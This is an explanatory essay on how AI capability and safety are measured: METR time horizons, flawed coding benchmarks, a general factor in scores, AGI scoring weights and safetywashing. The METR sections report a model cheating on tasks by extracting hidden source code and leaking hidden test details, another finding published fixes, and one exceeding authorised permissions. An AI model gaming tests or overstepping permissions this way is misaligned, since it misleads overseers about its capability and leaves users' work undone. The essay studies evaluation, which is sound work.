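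A program can meet the consistency rules with little competence. One that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet has consistent preferences, and so does one that is indifferent to everything. A chess program that resigns on its first move behaves as if it strongly prefers short games. Its choices are as consistent as Stockfish's, so we can't use consistency to judge which of them is the better player.

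A consistent ranking is evidence that some rule is at work, provided there are enough options. An agent that chooses at random between each pair of three options will produce a consistent ranking three times in four. With five options this happens about 12 per cent of the time, and with ten, about once in ten million. MacDermott and colleagues' search for the best-fitting goal is similar, because it tests only whether some goal would predict the agent's behaviour. An agent by the cliff scored 26.1 when it acted at random a tenth of the time, 2.9 when it did so half the time, and 0.09 at nine-tenths. In this experiment, the agents became less competent as they became less consistent. In CoinRun, however, the agent was very good at getting through levels even though its two parts valued different places.

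An apparent inconsistency can also disappear when outcomes are described in more detail. The person who trades in circles may like variety, and so prefer Y to X only when they already have X. With enough detail, any behaviour is consistent, because there is always some reward that a perfect planner would maximise by behaving that way. Before calling behaviour inconsistent, a tester has to decide which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about, just as Rajcic and Søgaard's tester has to decide which cheese counts as the same cheese.

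People don't entirely agree on the rules, either. Given a choice between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, many people choose the certain million. Given a choice between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, many of the same people choose the chance of five million. This breaks the fourth rule, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from each. Armstrong and Mindermann report that when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied this puzzle in 1974, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

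## When passing the test and doing the task differ

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The model cheated in some of the runs. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Each figure is a 50% time horizon. METR gives a model a set of software tasks and records how long people take to do the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, then finds the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If a model finished 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks, its horizon would be two hours. In January, METR (2026) published a warning from one of the method's authors that the horizon measures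 how much human labour a model can replace with a 50% chance of success, not how long the model can work on its own. The model might do the same work in only a few minutes.

The human times are rough. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for those who failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The highest and lowest figures for Sol differ by much more, a factor of about 24. Horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so a factor of 24 is about a year and a half of progress.

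### What METR counted as cheating

METR counted it as cheating when Sol improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

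METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the runs as successes gives over 270 hours, which would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five working years.

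METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. All three depend on which runs it caught, and a cheating run it missed would count as an honest success. There are also few long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and discarding Sol's cheating runs left no data for several of the informative ones. A result of 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks to measure anything. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

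### Which figure is the capability

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three as intended, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if we discard the cheating runs and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. To know what it could have done honestly, we need to know why it cheated. If it cheated only when it was stuck, it would have failed all five without cheating, and 30 per cent is right. If it cheated because that was quicker, it might have solved all five, and 80 per cent could be right. Discarding the runs assumes that it would have done as well on those five tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on the hard ones.

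One argument that 11.3 hours is too low is that a model that stole the answer was no longer attempting the task, so its failure, like a refusal, shouldn't be treated as inability. The argument for 11.3 hours is that someone who gives Sol a job wants it done, and on these tasks, with these instructions, Sol would finish a job of about that length as intended half the time.

The cheating runs also show skill. Getting hidden source code out of a test environment is hard, and companies pay security specialists to do similar things. If the criterion is to satisfy the scorer, Sol met it, and METR's records of those runs are accurate. But 270 hours is not a measure of that skill, because the figure is based on how long people took to do the tasks as intended, and nobody timed a person stealing the answers.

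A manager deciding whether to give Sol a week's work should go by the lowest figure, because a stolen answer would leave the work undone. For a tester who wants to know whether a model could automate AI research, underestimating it is the greater risk, since someone might later train out the cheating and keep the skill. The two can agree about what happened in the runs, but the manager is asking what the model does and the tester is asking what it could do, and "the real capability" could mean either.

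The difference also affects comparisons over time. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats, and models differ in this too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test on its own models. A model with exactly Sol's software skills that did not cheat would probably have a longer horizon than Sol under METR's usual rule.

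### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard programming test for AI models, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a real bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change must pass hidden tests that check whether it fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. Hardly anyone disputes that a bug fix should do both.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found material faults in 59.4 per cent. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a fix that calls the function anything else fails. In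 nearly a fifth, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the bug report. One report describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three, and the tests cover all three.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 audited problems, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked those problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, which made them more likely to be faulty than the rest. About 82 of them were faulty, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems, and there may be more among the problems that nobody audited. The 16 per cent is already above the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated.

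Faults like these can also help a model that has seen the answers. One problem required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that the setting may have been added in a particular version of the software. This was correct, and the model could only have known it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly.

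OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that is right, a model that solved every sound problem and no others would score about 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of those are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete fixes.

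All of these are proxy errors, and better tests would correct them. Someone can add the missing function name to the bug report, or write a test for the part of the fix that the old tests didn't cover, without changing anyone's idea of what a good fix is.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

Other comparisons find a gap in the opposite direction. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests that the projects' programmers had written 38 per cent of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and found that all of them needed more work before a project could add them to its code. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job properly. METR guessed that a person would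 need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the whole task.

METR's staff had not worked on those projects, but in March 2026 METR (2026) asked four of the projects' maintainers to review changes to the code. Maintainers are the programmers who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, without being told whether a person or a machine had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR estimated that inconsistency by including 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, of which the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent.

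Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 ranked above Claude Opus 4 by the tests (39 minutes to 35) but below it by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes to 4). These differences are small, and the estimates are uncertain because the problems don't vary much in length. METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again.

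Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else, and more thorough tests could catch those. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. That matters to a project with hundreds of contributors, which needs documentation and consistent style, but not to somebody who wants a script to rename their holiday photos. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which is a reason for a maintainer to avoid it but hardly matters for the photos. The maintainers also rejected a third of the accepted human changes. This may be partly noise, since they were working without their usual automatic checks, but it may also mean that maintainers disagree about how good a change must be. By asking more maintainers, METR could reduce the noise and better estimate how many would accept a change, but that estimate would still be of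 little use to somebody who only needs the script to work.

Adding tests also doesn't help with work that no program can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. METR has started to include some of that work. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, the organization had models design new tests of AI systems and asked its own researchers to judge the designs, and the researchers considered none of them useful.

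### Taking the shortcut away

METR could learn more about what Sol can do honestly by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, did something similar with Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). Opus first scored 87.1 per cent, but by Cursor's count, 63 per cent of its successes came from finding the published fix, either in the project's history or on the web. Counting those successes as failures would have left it with about 32 per cent. When Cursor sealed the history, restricted web access and ran the test again, Opus scored 73.0 per cent.

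So Opus could apparently solve most of the problems whose answers it had looked up. Discarding the look-ups would have given about 71 per cent, close to the sealed test result, though the match may be a coincidence. The figures are second-hand, and Cursor sells its own model, though that model's score fell by a similar amount.

Sealing blocks only the shortcuts the tester knows about. METR's January revision changed or removed tasks that were easy to exploit, but Sol still found ways to cheat five months later. METR also warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

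Before sealing anything, the tester has to decide what counts as a shortcut. In its 2025 comparison, METR excluded the runs where Claude had found the human programmer's fix online. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Both wanted to know whether a model can solve a problem without copying an existing solution. But a programmer whose website is down should copy a published fix if they find one. An employer who wants that kind of help should restore Opus's web access and go by the 87.1.

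## The general factor in benchmark scores

A model that is good at fixing bugs is usually good at science questions too. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported a similar pattern in people. Schoolchildren who did well in one subject, such as classics, French or mathematics, tended to do well in the others and to be better at telling musical notes apart. Spearman explained this by a general ability, *g*, that contributes to every test, plus a specific ability for each test. If AI models have something like *g*, we might be able to call one more capable than another without choosing a task first.

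Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a factor in a table of scores. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Vision | Average | Coding minus vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
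| W | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 10 |
| X | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 | −10 |
| Y | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 | −10 |
| Z | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 10 |

Each benchmark has a mean of 50, and the squared distances of the twelve scores from 50 add up to 1,700. If we used each model's average to predict all three of its scores, eight predictions would be wrong by 5 points and four would be exact, so the squared errors would add up to 200. The average therefore accounts for 1,500 of the 1,700, or 88 per cent. No other weighted sum does better, so the first component gives the three benchmarks equal weight. The second component is the difference between coding and vision, which accounts for the other 12 per cent.

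Each of these four models does at least as well on every benchmark as the one above it in the table, so their ranking hardly depends on which benchmarks a tester cares about. Changing the weights could at most produce a tie.

Real models aren't ordered so neatly, but a weaker version of the argument may still work. Spearman called it the "indifference of the indicator". Suppose every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the scores rise exactly in step and 0 means they are unrelated. If two testers each average ten tests, with none in common, their averages will have a correlation of about 0.96. A tester who cared about law and one who cared about chemistry would rank models in nearly the same order. If whatever helps with one task helps with most others, this shared order is a measure of competence that hardly depends on anyone's goals.

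### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks in its collection rank models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

For Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the same collection. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, for example 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Many models had no score on some tests, so Burnham filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.

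The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham couldn't at first explain this pattern, but a colleague recognised it as typical of Claude models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, though it matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding.

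Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also reduces many benchmarks to one number, but by a different method that psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the current version estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope α for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

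A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark separates models better when they are close to its difficulty, but less well when they are far from it.

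Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index used 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models. Epoch AI corrects scores for lucky guesses and known errors in the tests, and counts each model's best result on each benchmark.

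In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The original GPT-4 has a score of 126.2. Both newer models score clearly higher than GPT-4, but their intervals overlap too much to tell which of the two is better.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, acknowledges that a single number can't capture a model's capabilities, but assumes it can to keep the method simple. The resulting capability estimates still accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 75 per cent for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the index measures something that matters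 outside any one test, although capability scores and time horizons both rose steadily over the same years, which would produce some of the correlation anyway.

### Thomson's objection

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed from 1916 onwards that Spearman's pattern can appear without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them picked at random. Two tests will share 36 on average, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component will account for about 64 per cent of the variance. This component reflects how good the person is, on average, at the 100 separate abilities, rather than any single ability.

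*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found a *g*-like factor in AI, "Artificial General Ability", that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in benchmark results. We can't determine from a figure like this whether Spearman or Thomson is right.

Someone who only wants to buy a good model may not care whether the general factor is one ability or many. In Thomson's account, a person who is good at more of the 100 abilities will still tend to do better at any task that uses 60 of them. But a task that used only one would have a correlation of about 0.1 with the general factor, and a task that used none would have no correlation with it. Training a person in one ability would also not improve the others.

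Burnham makes a similar distinction for AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

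The evidence for each is mixed. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else, while early language models trained on ordinary web text beat specialised programs on many language tasks. The Claude component suggests that getting better at coding doesn't automatically make a model exceptional at mathematics, which Burnham considers only weak evidence for the contingent world. Burnham considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries somewhat stronger evidence, though specialised training could also turn out to help with other tasks.

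One could test this by checking whether scores on an unusual new benchmark rise with scores on other benchmarks. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks that the best models do badly on.

In a contingent world, the general factor would still predict performance, but it would partly reflect what customers had asked for and developers had chosen to work on, so it would not be goal-neutral. Someone with goals similar to those customers' could rely on it, while someone who wanted a model for an obscure purpose would have less reason to.

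### Which models, which tasks

The factor also depends on which models one compares. Suppose two old models score 10 and 30 on a law test and 30 and 10 on a chemistry test, and two new ones score 70 and 90 on law and 90 and 70 on chemistry. Law and chemistry scores have a correlation of 0.8 across all four models, but within each generation the model that is better at law is worse at chemistry. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this weakness, because METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in age will rank the same way on almost any test. The general factor is least useful for comparing models of about the same age, which is the choice a buyer usually faces.

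Published estimates of the factor's size vary accordingly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models released between 2019 and 2025. All the correlations were positive, but the one between code and hard knowledge was only 0.04. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor with 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper describes this partly as a limitation, because it implies that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found one general factor. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are too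 narrow.

Choosing the tasks also weights them. Ho and colleagues point out that if one benchmark were split into two similar halves, their method would in effect count it twice, although the questions and answers were the same. So a collection with more mathematics tests than writing tests gives mathematics more weight, whether or not anyone intended it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used", and economic value depends on what people will pay for. It also acknowledges that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field but score low on the index, as Maia presumably would.

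Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates each model's capability index from the benchmarks in a single field, which shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. A model might have an index of 155 overall and 160 for mathematics. The general collection had so few cybersecurity benchmarks that Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce an index for that field.

Nearly all the tasks in these collections also have agreed answers. A chess puzzle has a best move, a mathematics problem has a solution, and a bug fix has to pass its tests. The index needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out WebDev Arena, in which people vote for the web page they prefer out of two. A few of the 59 benchmarks, such as one for writing, presumably involve more judgement. Even on some tests meant to measure safety or ethics, scores correlate with the general factor.

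A high score on the general factor is evidence that a model will do well at tasks where people agree on what doing well means. A model that knows more law and makes fewer arithmetic mistakes would probably be a better divorce adviser, whether the spouse wants a quick settlement or the house. But the factor can't help us choose between two equally competent advisers who lean toward different outcomes, because scoring the benchmarks in the collection never required deciding which outcome is better.

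### Choosing the weights openly

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, state their weights. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by analysing how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each of ten domains is worth 10 per cent, and 100 per cent means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two models:

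| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no reweighting can put GPT-4 ahead. But the totals depend heavily on the weights. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97 per cent and GPT-4 would score 60. If only speed and the two kinds of long-term memory counted, both would score 23. Somebody could use the same results to argue that GPT-5 was nearly an AGI, or that it was no closer than GPT-4.

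The weight given to each ability would matter less in scoring people, because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Hendrycks and colleagues call the models' abilities "jagged" because the same system can be excellent in one domain and very poor in another. A theory based on correlations among people may be a good guide to which abilities to test in a machine, but it doesn't establish how much each should count when the machine is strong in some and weak in others.

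The skills within each domain are weighted too. In memory retrieval, 6 of the 10 points are for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and 4 are for not making things up. Both models got 4 points for the first skill and none for the second. A lawyer who needs accurate citations might give all 10 points to the second, and each model's total would then fall by 4.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and that many other schemes are possible and could be reasonable. They also recommend reporting the whole profile, since a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory storage would in effect have amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights a system earns 9 points for scoring 90 per cent on speed, even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next.

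The overall score also depends on how the domains are combined. Adding them up lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead averages over a range of rules, some of which penalise weak domains heavily. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from his total of 58 to 24. One of his rules, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would make the result zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Replacing them with one in a thousand would roughly double it.

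GPT-5 still ranks above GPT-4 by Fourati's measure, because it is at least as good in every domain. Two models with different strengths would be harder to rank. With equal weights, a version of GPT-4 with perfect long-term memory storage and no other improvement would score 37 to GPT-5's 57. It would overtake GPT-5 if memory storage counted for more than a quarter of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally. A school that wanted a tutor to remember its pupils from week to week might well give memory that much weight, but a company that wanted its code checked and could supply the whole project each time probably would not.

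## Safety and ethics benchmarks that mostly track general capability

A school choosing a tutor would want to know whether it is safe as well as capable. Developers publish separate safety scores from benchmarks that are supposed to measure ethics, honesty, fairness or resistance to misuse. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it tested were closely correlated with the general factor. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

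They began with 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They collected the scores of 26 chat models, put the benchmarks on the same scale, and took the first principal component, as Burnham did with Epoch AI's collection. This component accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance, and a model's position along it is its "capabilities score". The highest score was 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, and the lowest was −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

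They then ran the models on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the capabilities score. A negative correlation means that models that score as safer on that benchmark tend to be less capable. As an example of a high correlation, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5 per cent between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Pairs of their 12 ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

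As a check, they also compared the safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each of the 21 chat models for which they had or could estimate that figure.

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capabilities score (%) | Correlation with training computation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
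| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Jailbreaks, computer-generated text (GCG) | Resisting harmful requests with a misleading string attached | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting harmful requests in disguise | −31.4 | −15.2 |
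| Jailbreaks written by another model (TAP) | The same | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing story games without doing harm | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry (WMDP) | Not knowing things that help with weapons | −81.1 | −83.0 |
| Hazardous knowledge, cybersecurity (WMDP) | The same, for cyberattacks | −86.0 | −85.7 |
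| Hazardous knowledge, biology (WMDP) | The same, for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

The list of safety tests includes Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench because a large part of AI safety research concerns alignment, or getting systems to do what people want, and researchers often measure it by asking which answers people prefer. People tend to prefer answers from smarter models. The list includes GPQA because researchers use it to try out ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Epoch AI's index uses a subset of GPQA's questions to measure capability.

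Hazardous-knowledge scores follow capability as closely as ETHICS scores do, but in the opposite direction. A model that knows more biology also knows more of the biology that would help someone make a weapon. Ren and colleagues conclude that these tests are not prone to safetywashing, and a developer indeed cannot use a bigger model to advertise a better score on them. But whether the knowledge counts for or against a model depends on a judgement about what the model is for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which a safety benchmark may rate as worse than GPT-2 because GPT-2 cannot help design a weapon. The same answer to a question about viruses could raise a model's score on MMLU and lower its score on WMDP.

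### Knowing what is right and doing it

ETHICS, TruthfulQA and GPQA mostly test what a model knows, and a model can know what is ethical without acting ethically. MACHIAVELLI scores the choices a model makes in text adventures where it can seek power or harm other characters. The sycophancy test also measures conduct, because a model can know the right answer and still repeat the one its user wants to hear.

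Ren and colleagues suggest that recognising what people consider right is a capability, which improves along with reading and general knowledge, while acting on it is a propensity. Two of them, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, had helped create the ETHICS benchmark, so they were criticising their own work. They also warn that a benchmark that looks like a test of propensity might still track capability, and that distinctions of this sort "should never be relied upon or taken seriously" without measurement.

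TruthfulQA scores now largely measure knowledge. The benchmark's 817 questions were chosen because people often get them wrong, so it was reasonable to expect scores to depend on a model's tendency to repeat myths. Bigger models did worse at first, since they had picked up more of the myths, but still bigger ones reversed the trend. The correlation with capability also depends on how answers are marked. When chat models write out their answers, the share of true answers has a correlation of only 32.8 per cent with capability. A model can do well on this measure by replying "I have no comment", which isn't false. Requiring answers to be informative as well raises the correlation to 72.9 per cent.

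Arguments about other kinds of test have been no better at predicting the results. Ren and colleagues list arguments for and against treating robustness, meaning resistance to deceptive inputs, as separate from intelligence. One argument for separating them is that clever people are as vulnerable to poison as anyone else. One against is that a superintelligent system would surely not be fooled by a few altered pixels in a picture. Both sound plausible, but the answer depended on the benchmark. AdvGLUE, which adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to existing language tests, has a correlation of 65.5 per cent with capability. The original tests have a correlation of 61.7 per cent, so these changes made hardly any difference to what the scores measure. Tests using jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals, gave negative correlations.

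BBQ, a test of social bias, has two halves. In one, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so a stereotyped answer indicates bias. Scores on this half have a correlation of −37.3 per cent with capability. In the other half, the text contains the answer, and the correlation is 76.8 per cent. BBQ includes the second half as a comparison, but Google's report on its Gemma models presented the score on that half as a safety result. Everyone involved presumably wanted to measure bias, so this is a proxy error that is easy to correct.

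### Removing accuracy from a score

Calibration is a good example of a safety property that we can separate from capability by changing the formula used to measure it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about seventy of every hundred answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. A common measure is the Brier score, which penalises forecasts by their squared error, so lower is better.

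For this comparison Ren and colleagues used each model's accuracy on the dataset in question instead of the capabilities score. On MMLU, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, after they had reversed it so that higher was better. To explain this, they split the score in two. If *c* is the model's confidence in an answer and *p* is the share of answers at that level of confidence that are correct, then

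Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, doesn't depend on whether the stated confidence matches the accuracy, and it is small when nearly all the answers are right.

Suppose model A gets 60 per cent of questions right and always reports 60 per cent confidence. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. Model B gets 90 per cent right and always reports 99 per cent confidence. Its calibration term is 0.09², or 0.008, and its refinement term is 0.09, so its Brier score is about 0.098. Lower scores are better, so B does much better than A, even though A's confidence is exactly right and B makes mistakes ten times as often as its confidence implies. Correcting B's confidence to 90 per cent would improve its score by only 0.008, while raising A's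 accuracy to 70 per cent and adjusting its confidence to match would improve its score by 0.03.

The RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the first term, leaves out refinement, and its correlation with accuracy on MMLU was 20.1 per cent. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the correlation was 98.5 per cent for the Brier score and 15.2 per cent for the calibration error. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare ways of calibrating a single model, but they recommend the calibration error instead. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the correlation for the calibration error was higher, at 47.9 per cent among chat models, which is above their own threshold for a low correlation.

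The refinement term is also useful because it reflects how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Model C gets 60 per cent of questions right, like A. It reports 100 per cent confidence on half of the questions and is always right about those. On the other half, it reports 20 per cent confidence and is right one time in five. Both models have a calibration error of zero, but C's Brier score is 0.08, a third of A's, and C's users know which answers to check. A regulator who wants to know whether a model exaggerates its certainty should use the calibration error, but a doctor relying on the answers has good reason to prefer the Brier score.

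### What follows from a correlation

As with Epoch AI's correlations, a wide spread of models may inflate the figures. Ren and colleagues' sample ranges from tiny models to some of the largest then available for download, and bigger models tend to have had more of everything, including more careful training. A high correlation between ETHICS and the capabilities score therefore doesn't show that the two measure the same thing. The comparison with the SAT and the ACT is weaker than it looks, because the students who take those exams are mostly about the same age, so no such spread explains why their scores rise together.

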